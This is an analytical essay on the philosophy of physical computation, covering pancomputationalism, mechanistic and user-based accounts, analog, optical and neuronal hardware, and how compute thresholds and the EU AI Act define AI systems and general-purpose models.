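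Scheutz argues that a wall can satisfy both of Copeland's conditions. He treats the wall's surface as its input and its interior as its state, then assigns labels one interval at a time, choosing each new label to fit the automaton's rules. Here too, the person assigning the labels applies the rules, and the wall only has to keep changing. Scheutz thinks his example shows that an adequate account of implementation is still missing, not that walls compute.

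Copeland also hoped to avoid limited pancomputationalism, but Campbell and Yang argue in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* that on his account every deterministic physical system still computes some function.

### Meaning and information

Semantic accounts also require that the states represent something. Their slogan, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is "no computation without representation". Shagrir recently defended this view in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. This requirement excludes the rock in the sun, because its temperature represents nothing even when it is matched with A and B.

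How much else a representation requirement excludes depends on what counts as representing something. If anyone can make the rock's temperature stand for a number just by saying so, the rock computes again. A stricter theory of representation would prevent that, but might also exclude real computers. Turing's machine that prints 0 1 0 1 forever computes whether or not the digits represent anything. A semantic theorist can reply that they represent numbers, but then needs to explain why the rock's states can't represent A and B. In his post *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini grants that requiring representation might avoid pancomputationalism, but he rejects the requirement because he thinks computation doesn't need representation. He prefers a mechanistic account, on which only special kinds of mechanism compute.

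In a 2024 book, Piccinini and Neal Anderson instead add the condition that the physical state must reveal exactly as much about the course of the computation as the abstract state does. The rock fails because its temperature reveals too much. A temperature of 12° shows whether the automaton is in A for the first or second time, which the state A alone does not. The same reasoning counts against Putnam's minutes and the ticks of a clock. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that the book classes ordinary mapping and semantic accounts as "weak" and reserves "strong" for cases where an agent can also use the object for a computational purpose, as with electronic computers.

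This is probably the most precise test for the rock, and it explains why the earlier tricks felt like cheating. But under a very strict reading, chips could fail it too. A voltage slightly below its full level might show that the wire carried a 0 a moment ago, and the abstract 1 doesn't include that information. Engineers ignore such differences, and a usable version of the test would have to specify which ones they may ignore.

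### How many operations did the rock perform?

If any mapping is allowed, no object performs a definite number of operations. Putnam divided seven minutes into seven steps, but on his assumptions he could have chosen any number. With 10^25 steps of 4.2 × 10^-23 seconds each, and one addition matched with each step, the rock would reach the EU threshold by 12:07. We could also group all the states of a data centre into one, so that it spends an entire training run in a single state and performs no arithmetic. Fresco (2014), in *The triviality “account” examined*, says that Putnam's and Searle's views leave no fact of the matter about what digital computation is. There would then be no fact about how much computation went into a model.

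Naming a unit in the law doesn't solve this by itself. A floating-point addition is just as abstract as the states A and B, and someone free to choose any mapping can find as many additions in a rock as they like. The law also needs fixed labels for which parts of the machine hold numbers and which voltages there count as 0 and 1. Chip designers choose these labels before they make the chip, and the same labels apply to every program that runs on it. The labels therefore meet Copeland's conditions. A working multiplier also has the structure Chalmers requires, with separate parts that would also give the right product for other numbers.

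Once the labels are fixed, counting becomes a factual matter. Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues in *Computation in Context* that even if any object could be regarded as computing anything, claims about what it computes are not trivial once the context supplies a particular way of regarding it. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, likewise holds that devices really do compute, but only because somebody has labelled their internal states. Even Searle saw no problem with commercial computers, since their users supply the interpretation. His argument was about brains, whose states no designer has labelled.

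So a rule whose unit is set by convention can avoid counting the rock and the wall as computing, provided the convention also covers the labels. The labels come from the people who design and use the chips, not from mathematics, so this part of the answer is empirical.

Which operation an object computes can depend on the labels. For example, a circuit might have two inputs and an output that is high only when both inputs are high. This circuit computes "and" if high means 1, but "or" if high means 0. *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* (2022) distinguishes the question of which computation an object performs from the question of whether it computes at all. For a commercial chip, the designers' documentation settles both.

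The convention also has to specify a level of description, since one multiplication can be counted as many operations on single bits. Searle describes a computer that multiplies six by eight by adding six to itself seven times, in binary. Similarly, processors without floating-point circuits can use software to carry out each floating-point operation as a series of whole-number operations. A rule that counts only floating-point operations would count each series as one operation. If the rule also counts whole-number operations, it has to specify whether to count the operations in the series, the floating-point operation they carry out, or both.

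## Analog, optical and living hardware: identifying computers by how they are built and used

A digital chip's documentation shows which voltages stand for which numbers and what each instruction does. A bucket of water and a dish of brain cells have no such documentation, yet researchers have used both to process signals in ways that look like computation. An optical chip has documentation, but it describes light passing through a grid, with no separate additions or multiplications to count. Three accounts of computation are useful for these cases because they depend on how people build and use a device as well as on its formal structure.

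### Smith and computing as practised

Brian Cantwell Smith thought that the theory of Turing machines left out most of computing. In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996) and the essay "The Foundations of Computing" (2002), he argued that a theory of computing has to fit what programmers and engineers actually do. Fresco's *An Analysis of the Criteria for Evaluating Adequate Theories of Computation* (2008) calls this the empirical criterion, one of three that Smith set. The other two require the theory to explain the concepts it relies on and to be solid enough to support the claim that minds compute. Smith called the subject matter "computation in the wild". Course notes from the University at Buffalo, *Brian Cantwell Smith on "What Is Computing?"* (2010), take this to include every aspect of what computers are and how people use them.

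In a draft of his book *Computational Reflections*, Smith says that computing always combines a physical mechanism with an interpretation of what its states mean. Suppose people say that one part of a computer's memory holds the program and the other holds the data. Changing the contents of either part can change what the machine does, and nothing in the patterns of bits shows which is which, so the division comes from whoever interprets the machine. For example, one could call a neural network's parameters either data that a short program reads or most of the program itself.

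Smith also argues that the limits Turing proved depend on how a machine represents its subject matter. Suppose we write each program with an extra symbol at the end, 1 if it stops and 0 if it runs forever. A machine could then tell which programs stop by reading one symbol, which no Turing machine can otherwise do for every program. This is cheating in the same way as Siegelmann and Sontag's infinitely long weights, but Smith's point is that it is cheating because of a restriction on how physical marks may stand for things. A mathematician can answer that Turing's proof fixes the notation at the start, and that the limit is then a theorem like any other. I think both are right, but the mathematician's answer doesn't explain why we should use that notation for real machines.

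Smith's empirical criterion tests theories, so it can't determine by itself whether a bucket computes. But it counts heavily against any theory that implies the machines engineers call analog computers don't compute. Smith's own view of computers is very inclusive. The blog post *The Coming of "The Age of Significance"?* objects that if a computer is just a material system with meaning, then paintings and DVD players are computers too.

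### Mechanisms that have a function

Piccinini prefers a mechanistic account of computation, based on function, to semantic accounts based on meaning. As BSPS's *Physical Computation* summarises it, a computing system is a mechanism that has the function of processing "vehicles" according to rules. A vehicle is whatever the machine manipulates, such as voltages or the rotation of a shaft. A function is what something is for, so a heart's function is to pump blood, even though it also makes a noise. On this account, a wall can't run a word processor, however we label its molecules, because nothing in it is for processing anything.

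The account covers both analog and digital machines. A digital machine works with digits, which it can reliably tell apart under normal conditions. An analog machine works with quantities that vary continuously, so it can measure them only to within a margin of error.

Piccinini also requires the vehicles to be medium-independent, which means roughly that the rule doesn't mention what they are made of. Voltages and water levels can both follow a rule for addition, whereas a recipe for bread works only with certain ingredients. Corey Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that this requirement can be read in two ways and that the account fails on both, in one case because too many things count as computing. A commenter on the blog post *Does Computation Require Representation?* had a similar worry about simple enzymes, which also respond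 to differences in what they work on. Piccinini replied that some people think bacteria compute, and that on his account whether they do is an empirical question.

### Encoding, predicting and decoding

In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013) include a user in their account of computation. In their example, someone encodes the binary sum 01 + 10 by setting the voltages in two registers, with high for 1 and low for 0. The circuit then changes state according to physical laws, and someone decodes the resulting voltages as 11. Nobody has to do the sum on paper, because past tests of the circuit give good reason to expect the decoded answer to be correct.

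On this account, a computer user uses a physical object to predict the result of some mathematics, the reverse of a physicist using mathematics to predict what a physical object will do. The user needs a tested theory of how the device works, a settled way to put data in and read results out, at least one basic operation the device can carry out, and good reason to think that these together give correct answers. Labels chosen after the fact, which Copeland also ruled out, fail this test because they can't be used to predict anything.

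The "computational entity" is whoever or whatever does the encoding and decoding. It doesn't have to be human, since one computer can use another. Horsman and colleagues insist that whether one is present is a matter of fact, much as one can see whether a student is using a calculator. A cat that happens to type out a program for a differential equation isn't solving one, because cats can't encode differential equations. The human computers of Turing's day were parts of the computer, not computational entities, when they worked through small pieces of a calculation without access to the encoding or decoding.

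Horsman and colleagues say that a device whose output nobody decodes is only potentially a computer, just as hieroglyphs communicated nothing during the centuries when nobody could read them. On this view, if a training run crashed and nothing ever read its results, the chips would have carried out their multiplications without computing. This will rarely matter in practice, because software monitors a run throughout and software can be a computational entity. But a regulator would do better to count the operations the chips executed than to ask whether anyone used the result.

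### Which machines belong in the sample

One objection to basing a definition on practice is that it seems circular. To find out what computers have in common, we first have to pick out some computers, which seems to require the definition we are looking for. One criterion Fresco takes from Piccinini is that the right things should turn out to compute, and applying it requires knowing what the right things are.

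One reply compares computers to water. People could point to water in lakes and wells long before they knew its composition. Once chemists had studied such samples and found that they were mostly H2O, they could count ice as water and exclude some other clear liquids. In the 1970s Putnam used this example to argue that a word can refer to a kind of thing before anyone can define it. Similarly, we can start from machines that everyone agrees are computers, as Horsman and colleagues do with a laptop running a calculation and a server handling search queries. Once we know what makes those machines computers, we can judge the unclear cases and perhaps drop some of the original ones.

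This removes the circularity, but the analogy works only if the samples share an underlying nature, as samples of water do. Jade turned out to be two minerals that people had given one name because they look alike and have similar uses. Smith came to think that the things we call computing also lack a shared underlying nature. In *Computational Reflections* he recommends giving up computing as a basic category and starting from a much wider class of systems that are physical, active and meaningful. A computer may also be like Searle's chair, with no hidden nature to discover.

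The choice of samples also matters. Someone who studied only digital chips would probably conclude that computation requires digits, which would exclude a machine that did scientific calculations for years.

### The differential analyser

Vannevar Bush and his colleagues completed a differential analyser at MIT in 1931. It solved differential equations, which relate a quantity to the rate at which it changes. Its main part was the integrator, a flat disc with a small upright wheel resting on it. The further the wheel is from the disc's centre, the faster the disc turns it. If the wheel has a radius of 1 cm and rests 2 cm from the centre, one turn of the disc turns it twice. As the disc turns, the wheel's total rotation continuously adds up its distance from the centre. If shafts and gears use this rotation to increase the distance, the distance grows at a rate proportional to its own size,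 like money earning compound interest.

All three accounts classify the analyser as a computer. Engineers built it to calculate and used it that way. Its function was to process rotations by a rule that could equally be applied to voltages. Its users knew how it worked, set the starting values and read off the result. Horsman and colleagues also list the general-purpose analog computer as one of only three models of computation claimed to be universal, along with ordinary and quantum Turing machines. Turing's description fits the analyser badly because it has no list of symbols and no separate steps. Digital computers have long since replaced it.

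The number of digital operations equivalent to the analyser's movement depends on which program we compare it with. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own size for one unit of time, reaching about 2.718. The analyser does this in one continuous movement, while a digital program has to use steps. At each step, the simplest method multiplies the current rate by the length of the step and adds the result to the quantity. It takes 500 steps, or 1,000 operations, to come within one part in a thousand of the right answer. The standard Runge–Kutta method estimates the rate four times per step and reaches the same accuracy in two steps, or 24 operations.

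### The bucket

*Pattern Recognition in a Bucket* (Fernando and Sojakka, 2003) used water to help a perceptron, a simple neural network that adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total exceeds a set level. According to Dragicevic, LEGO motors vibrated the water in a transparent tank over an overhead projector, and a camera recorded the ripples and sent the data to the perceptron.

One task was XOR, in which the answer should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron can't do this alone. Whatever the weights, its totals for (0,1) and (1,0) have the same sum as its totals for (0,0) and (1,1), so the first two can't both be above the level while the other two are below it. Waves can help because they interfere with each other. As a simplified example, suppose the ripples supply a third number that is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Adding the two inputs and subtracting twice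 the third number then gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The real setup gave the perceptron about 700 extra numbers, which Fernando and Sojakka described as excessive for such a small problem (quoted in Heil 2021).

The harder task was telling the spoken word "zero" from "one", with 20 samples of each. Heil gives a training accuracy of about 99% with the water and 75% without it. Training accuracy is measured on the same recordings used to set the perceptron's weights, so these figures don't show how well the bucket would do with new ones. Researchers now call the general method reservoir computing and have tried it with many other materials.

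On the mechanistic account, a bucket of water in a shed doesn't compute, because processing signals isn't its function. The water in the experiment arguably does, since the experimenters gave it that function. But the rule it follows is just how waves move in that tank, and it isn't clear that such a rule is independent of the medium. If it is, a great many other physical processes could count as computing too, which is close to Maley's objection.

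Under Horsman and colleagues' account, whether the water counts as part of a computer can depend on the task. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the experimenters could test them all, and anyone could then rely on the setup for the answer. Speech has no such limit on its inputs, and a perceptron that fits 40 recordings whose words are already known has predicted nothing. It would have to recognise new recordings before the water could count as part of a speech-recognising computer. Even then, Horsman and colleagues would be cautious about a larger tank. They point out that people have used slime moulds to find short paths with only a description of the inputs and outputs. Without a theory of why such a system works, nobody can be confident that a larger version will behave the same way.

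### Neurons that play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected cultures of mouse or human neurons to the video game Pong. Each array of electrodes carried about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture through the place and frequency of electrical pulses. Activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, every electrode gave a short, regular pulse. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation. Kagan and colleagues expected the cells to change their activity in ways that made this unpredictable stimulation rarer.

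The experiment compared 239 sessions in which living cells played the full game with 160 control sessions. In the controls, the array held only the liquid that feeds the cells, random noise moved the paddle, or the cells moved it without information about the ball. Rallies got longer from the first five minutes to the next fifteen only when living cells played the full game. Human cells did worse than most of the controls at first, so some of their improvement came from a low start, but by the end both kinds of cells did better than every control group. In a further 486 sessions, cultures that received information about the ball improved over time only if they also received feedback after hits and misses.

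This is good evidence that the cultures adapted to the game. It is harder to say whether they computed. Smith would easily have found an interpretation, since the electrode positions represent the ball's position. The mechanistic account requires a function and a rule. Neurons in a brain plausibly have the function of processing signals, but these cells no longer belong to an animal, so their function would have to come from the experimenters. Nobody can state the rule by which a given culture moves the paddle.

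Horsman and colleagues distinguish computing from experiment and engineering by what people blame when the result is wrong. People who blame the theory are doing an experiment, while those who blame the device and redesign it are doing engineering. Kagan and colleagues did some of both with DishBrain. They tested a theory about neurons, and over three pilot studies they changed how the ball's position reached the cells, which made the rallies longer. By this standard, DishBrain was not yet computing, because nobody could rely on a culture to produce a known function of its input.

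In 2025 Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, launched the CL1, a commercial unit with human neurons on a chip. Under Smith's criterion, a theory of computation has to fit practice, which now includes what buyers do with the CL1. But Horsman and colleagues require a theory of the device, which a sale doesn't supply and which may be hard to get. Kagan and colleagues note that DishBrain's cells settle at random relative to the regions that move the paddle, so each culture has to organise itself anew.

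### Multiplying with light

Optical multipliers are the most relevant of these devices to AI because they multiply matrices. In the usual design, the brightness of each beam represents a number. A component that lets through 30% of the light multiplies that number by 0.3, and a detector that receives several beams adds their numbers.

*An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and Yu, 2025) describes PACE, a chip made by Lightelligence. It has more than 16,000 optical components and works with a 64 × 64 matrix, according to Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light*. A cycle can take as little as 3 nanoseconds. The review *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* gives PACE's average accuracy as 7.61 bits, enough to distinguish about 195 levels. The system keeps errors that small by correcting its inputs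 with lookup tables and controlling its temperature.

PACE solves Ising problems, where the task is to find the lowest-energy arrangement of a set of magnets that each point up or down. The chip multiplies the current arrangement by a matrix of the forces between the magnets, uses the result to update the arrangement, and repeats. The designers add some random noise because it helps the chip get out of poor solutions. The review reports that PACE finds solutions about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs, the kind of chip that trains most AI models.

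Another optical processor, from the company Lightmatter, has four 128 × 128 cores and runs neural networks that have already been trained. Nature Asia (2025) reports that it runs the language model BERT and the image model ResNet about as accurately as electronic processors do. It has also generated Shakespeare-like text, classified film reviews and played Atari games.

Both chips pass all three tests fairly easily. Engineers designed them to multiply matrices and have a good theory of how the light behaves, and ordinary electronics encode the inputs and decode the results. The chips' limited accuracy doesn't disqualify them, because Horsman and colleagues require only that the answer be close enough for its purpose.

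### Zero operations or 8,192

In one pass, PACE multiplies a 64 × 64 matrix by a list of 64 numbers. A digital chip would need 64 multiplications and 63 additions for each of the 64 results, or 4,096 multiplications and 4,032 additions in all. Engineers usually count one addition for each multiplication, which rounds the total up to 8,192 operations.

A literal count of FLOP gives zero, because nothing stores a number as digits and an exponent while the light passes through the grid. An equivalence count gives 8,192, the number of operations a digital chip would need to get the same result.

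Literal counting could defeat the purpose of a compute threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model with optical chips of this size for all the matrix products and used electronics for one further operation on each result. A literal count would include only the 64 electronic operations out of every 8,256 in an equivalence count. A run of 10^26 operations on the equivalence count would come to about 8 × 10^23 on the literal count, well below the European and Californian thresholds, though the model would be practically the same. On the chip in MIT's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency*, even the steps between the matrix products mostly use light. The chip runs a three-layer network this way and converts the answer to electronic form only at the end.

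Equivalence counting is clearly better for optical multipliers, but it needs conventions. Physics World reports that the lists PACE works with are binary. A digital program doesn't need to multiply by 0 or 1. It can just add up the entries it needs, so a pass would take at most 4,032 additions. The figure of 8,192 applies only if the program multiplies anyway. PACE's accuracy of 7.61 bits is also closer to 8-bit whole-number arithmetic than to most floating-point formats, so "8,192 operations" is a more accurate description than "8,192 FLOP".

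The Commission's formula, 6 × P × D, is already an equivalence count of this kind, since it gives Llama 3.3 the same total whether electronic or optical hardware did the multiplications. But it assumes that training consists of ordinary forward and backward passes through the whole network. In the bucket experiment, training adjusted only the perceptron and left the water unchanged, so the factor of 6 would have no basis there.

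It is hard to say which calculation the bucket or the neurons are equivalent to. XOR is a single operation on two bits, but simulating the water that helped to produce it could take a hundred million operations a second, assuming a grid of 100 × 100 points, a thousand updates a second and ten operations per point. DishBrain raises the same problem. A program needs only a few comparisons per frame to move a paddle towards a ball, whereas simulating a million neurons would take far more, and nobody agrees on how much detail such a simulation needs. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* avoids the problem by comparing cultures with AI programs on sample efficiency, which is how much they learn from a given amount of play. An equivalence count works only for a device with a specified job, such as multiplying a matrix of a known size.

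None of the devices described here has trained a large model. PACE solved optimisation problems, Lightmatter's processor ran existing models, and the optical chips that have trained networks worked on small tasks, such as sorting images of 112 × 112 pixels. Someone may have trained a large model on such hardware without disclosing it, but a company would have good reason to announce it. At 8,192 operations every 3 nanoseconds, a single PACE chip would take about 116,000 years to perform 10^25 operations, compared with about a thousand years for an Nvidia A100 at its peak rate.

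## The EU definition of an AI system: which programs the rules cover

The EU's AI Act separates AI from ordinary software by defining an "AI system". The definition sets no threshold for computation, so a scoring program that a laptop can train in seconds may count as AI even if a simulation that needs an entire supercomputer does not.

Article 3(1) of the AI Act, as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines an AI system as a "machine-based" system designed to run with some autonomy. It may adapt after deployment. To meet stated or unstated objectives, it "infers" from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, that can affect physical or virtual environments. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, did not change this wording.

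The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the definition into seven elements. The Commission approved a draft of the guidelines in February 2025 and adopted them in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

### Machines, including living ones

"Machine-based" covers both hardware and software, and the guidelines add that an AI system must be "computationally driven". They count quantum computers as machine-based, along with biological or organic systems "so long as they provide computational capacity". Cultured neurons that play Pong could count as a machine, but only if they compute, and the guidelines don't define computing. The missing definition may not matter for a commercial unit like the CL1, because its neurons sit on an electronic chip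 that is plainly a machine. The guidelines don't mention optical chips, but nothing in the text excludes them.

A rock is not an AI system under Article 3(1), because the definition requires a system that somebody designed to operate. This also excludes Searle's wall, whatever labels one attaches to its molecules. Piccinini's account likewise makes an object's purpose part of the test. The definition also requires the system to be machine-based, but every program on an ordinary computer meets that requirement.

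### Elements that ordinary software can meet

Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". According to the European Commission, a system has autonomy if a person enters the input and the system then produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. Read loosely, this covers ordinary software, and arguably a pocket calculator, since nobody specifies its answer to 3 × 5. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) notes that the Commission's wording could also be read more strictly, so that a system running only on rules written by people has no autonomy. Autonomy would then mean nearly the same as inference.

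Under the Act, an AI system "may" be adaptive but doesn't have to be, so a language model whose parameters stay fixed once it is on sale can still be an AI system. An objective can be a goal the developer wrote into the program, such as minimising an error, or one that people can work out from the program's behaviour.

The last two elements of the definition concern a system's outputs and their effects on an environment. The Commission acknowledges that software has made predictions for decades, and it counts data flows and other software as part of an environment. A payroll program that decides whether to issue a payment seems to meet both elements, which leaves inference as the element that separates AI from other software.

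### What it means to infer

The AI Act uses "inference" more broadly than machine learning does, where the word usually means running a finished model. The European Commission takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer mainly to the building phase, when a system acquires its way of turning inputs into outputs. The system can acquire it through machine learning, or through logic- and knowledge-based methods that reason from facts and rules encoded by experts. The Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

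The test therefore depends on how a program was made. Suppose a programmer writes a spam filter by hand, and a learning algorithm produces another that gives the same output as the first for every possible email. The two filters compute the same function, but under the Act, probably only the learned one would be an AI system. A regulator would have to find out how each filter was made to tell them apart.

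Knowledge-based methods are harder to classify. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although doctors supplied the rules, because the systems combine those rules to reach conclusions about new patients. But it excludes a chess program that uses minimax, which it calls a classical heuristic. Minimax looks several moves ahead and assumes that both players will choose their best move. This exclusion seems inconsistent, because minimax is a search method and the guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the knowledge-based techniques that make a system AI.

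Chess programs of this kind are one of four groups that the guidelines exclude. The other three are systems for basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database or charting sales; systems that make simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast; and systems that improve mathematical optimisation, the search for values that make some quantity as large or small as possible.

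The guidelines exclude each group for a different reason. They exclude basic data processing because people set all the rules it follows. For optimisation, they treat many years of established use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing, so a method that now counts as AI could lose that status after enough years of use. They exclude simple prediction systems because of their performance, if a "basic statistical learning rule" could achieve it. Taken literally, this would exclude a deep neural network that forecasts no better than an average.

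### A sum, a regression, a simulation and a neural network

A spreadsheet formula that adds up a column clearly falls outside the definition, because a person wrote the rule and the numbers in the column don't change it. The guidelines classify standard spreadsheet software as basic data processing, unless it includes AI features.

The same spreadsheet can usually fit a straight line to data, though, which is linear regression. Say three flats of 40, 60 and 80 square metres rent for €750, €900 and €1,350. The line that minimises the sum of the squared errors is

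rent = 100 + 15 × size

and it puts a flat of 50 square metres at €850. A person decided that the rule should be a straight line, but the 100 and the 15 came from the data. It isn't obvious whether a person "solely" defined this rule.

The guidelines mention regression by name but leave unclear whether the rules cover it. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve optimisation or that speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Logistic regression predicts a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The paragraph may exclude regression itself, or it may exclude only tools for speeding up regression, which would leave the status of regression unchanged.

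Poretschkin finds two problems with the paragraph. First, it says that the excluded models can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing, whereas the Act's preamble says that inferring does go beyond it. Second, fitting a regression means minimising an error, as does training almost any machine-learning model, and neither normally has anything to do with speeding up an optimisation method. The law firm Matheson complained more generally in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"* that the guidelines don't give businesses the legal certainty they had hoped for.

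The drafting history doesn't help much. As Poretschkin recounts, the Commission's first proposal listed AI techniques in an annex that included general statistical methods. Critics objected that this would cover a lot of conventional software. A later draft from the Council, which represents the member states, removed the annex and classed logistic regression as machine learning in a recital. The definition in the final Act names no particular technology.

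To make the borderline cases comparable, Poretschkin sorts programs by what the data determine:

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people wrote the whole rule | Hard-coded rules |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Linear or logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several prepared options to use | Automatic selection of variables |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision tree |
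| 4 | The features that the rule works with | Deep neural network |

If the guidelines exclude regression, levels 0 and 1 fall outside the definition, level 2 is uncertain, and level 3 is clearly AI. If estimating numbers from data is enough to make a program an AI system, only level 0 falls outside. We can't determine which reading is correct from the table or from any theorem about regression.

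The choice matters for credit scoring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Poretschkin built two scorecards from the records of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard gives an applicant points for each characteristic and adds them up. An applicant with no payments 30 to 59 days late might gain 8 points, while one with two or more might lose 29. An algorithm chose the ranges and selected the variables for the first scorecard, and people did both by hand for the second, using tables of statistics. Logistic regression then set the weights in both scorecards.

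Poretschkin puts the first at level 3 and the second at level 1, but they perform almost identically. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the first ranks the pair correctly about 85.2% of the time and the second about 85.0%. For late payments of 30 to 59 days, both ended up with the same ranges. If level 1 isn't AI, a bank could avoid the rules for high-risk systems by having an employee choose the ranges, with almost no change in which applicants it turns down. This is a good reason to include regression, at least where the Act lists the use as high-risk. But if regression were included everywhere, any spreadsheet that predicts next month's sales from a fitted line would be an AI system.

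The third program is a weather simulation. It divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and water move between them. Clouds are often smaller than a box and need a slow calculation of their own, so a developer might train a neural network to imitate that calculation. The European Commission puts such a simulation outside the definition because the neural network only makes an established physical model faster. Poretschkin's rule for the scorecards would lead to the opposite result, because it gives the whole program the level of its highest-level component, and a neural network is always at level 4.

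The guidelines don't cover the case where the network does more and more of the forecast, until it predicts tomorrow's weather directly from today's measurements. There would then be no physical model left to speed up, so the reason for the exclusion would no longer apply. The line is just as unclear for systems that learn to predict demand. The guidelines exclude a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth, but classify a system that predicts energy consumption from smart meters and weather forecasts as AI. They describe the satellite system as performing about as well as established methods and the energy system as more accurate, which suggests that the classification depends on performance.

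A deep neural network that classifies images or writes text is AI on every reading. The guidelines single out its ability to learn features from raw data, which corresponds to Poretschkin's level 4. However, the mathematics gives no sharp boundary at which the law should start to apply. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A single unit in a neural network can do the same calculation, and adding units and layers lets the network learn its own features.

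### From AI systems to general-purpose models

The rules that use training compute apply to models, which the Act treats separately from systems. The Act does not define AI models in general. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" with additional properties, and the Commission's guidelines on systems do not address how models and systems differ. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 policy and technical documents and screened 896 academic papers. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models.

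Sun and colleagues propose that, for neural networks, the model is the trained parameters and the architecture, and the system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under this definition, Llama 3.3 is a model, and a chatbot that adds a website, standing instructions and a filter to it is a system. The distinction can determine who is responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the app rather than the underlying model because components of the app had led the model to produce the material.

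Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission considered it impossible to list those tasks precisely, so its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use an indicator that is easier to check. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or produce images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

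The number comes from the Act's preamble, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, using the formula 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts looked at eight models of about this size, ranging from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

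An earlier proposal set the compute threshold at 10^22 and had no condition about outputs, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The European Commission explains that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it no longer thought representative. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by Epoch AI of at least 201 models that had used at least 10^23, with another 126 that possibly had.

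### When function overrides the count

The European Commission gives the example of a speech-transcription model with a total of 10^24 FLOP. It meets both parts of this test because it produces text, but it is still excluded because its task is narrow. For the same reason, the Commission excludes models that only read text aloud or sharpen images. A chess or weather model with the same total fails the test because it doesn't generate language, images or video from text.

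A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose in the unusual case that it can do a wide range of tasks well. Developers who find training methods that need less compute therefore can't rely on a low total to keep a capable model outside the rules.

Function takes priority over training compute because the Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, and the figure of 10^23 FLOP appears only in guidelines, which can't change the Act. The practical reason is that a FLOP total doesn't show what data the model was trained on. Training on a trillion words of varied text can produce a model that writes code and answers medical questions, while the same amount of arithmetic on recordings and transcripts may produce one that only transcribes speech well. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and says it may use benchmarks (standard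 sets of test questions) in the future.

Someone still has to decide what counts as narrow. Suppose a transcription model also translates, summarises meetings and answers questions about what people said. At some point it stops being a transcription tool, but the guidelines set no number of tasks or required score. Engineers with good records can do most of the work of counting FLOP, but to assess generality, someone has to try the model on different tasks and judge whether it does them competently.

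### Which evaluations follow

For systems, the duties depend mainly on use. According to the European Commission, the Act imposes no duties for most AI systems. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) says that the intended purpose is generally the key criterion for classifying a system as high-risk. Providers and users of high-risk systems will have duties that include managing risks, checking data quality and arranging human oversight. Providers will also have to complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the requirements. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

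The duties for general-purpose models depend on capability. According to the European Commission, every provider needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, and most must also keep technical documentation. Only providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, must evaluate the model itself. The provider of a typical model between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP must therefore produce these documents but doesn't have to evaluate the model's safety, unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

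Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a bank built a credit-scoring system on Llama 3.3, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the system's provider would have to show that it met the high-risk requirements. Meta would have no duty to evaluate the model for systemic risk, because its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. If the bank used the handmade scorecard instead, it might have no duties under the Act, depending on how a court reads paragraph 42.

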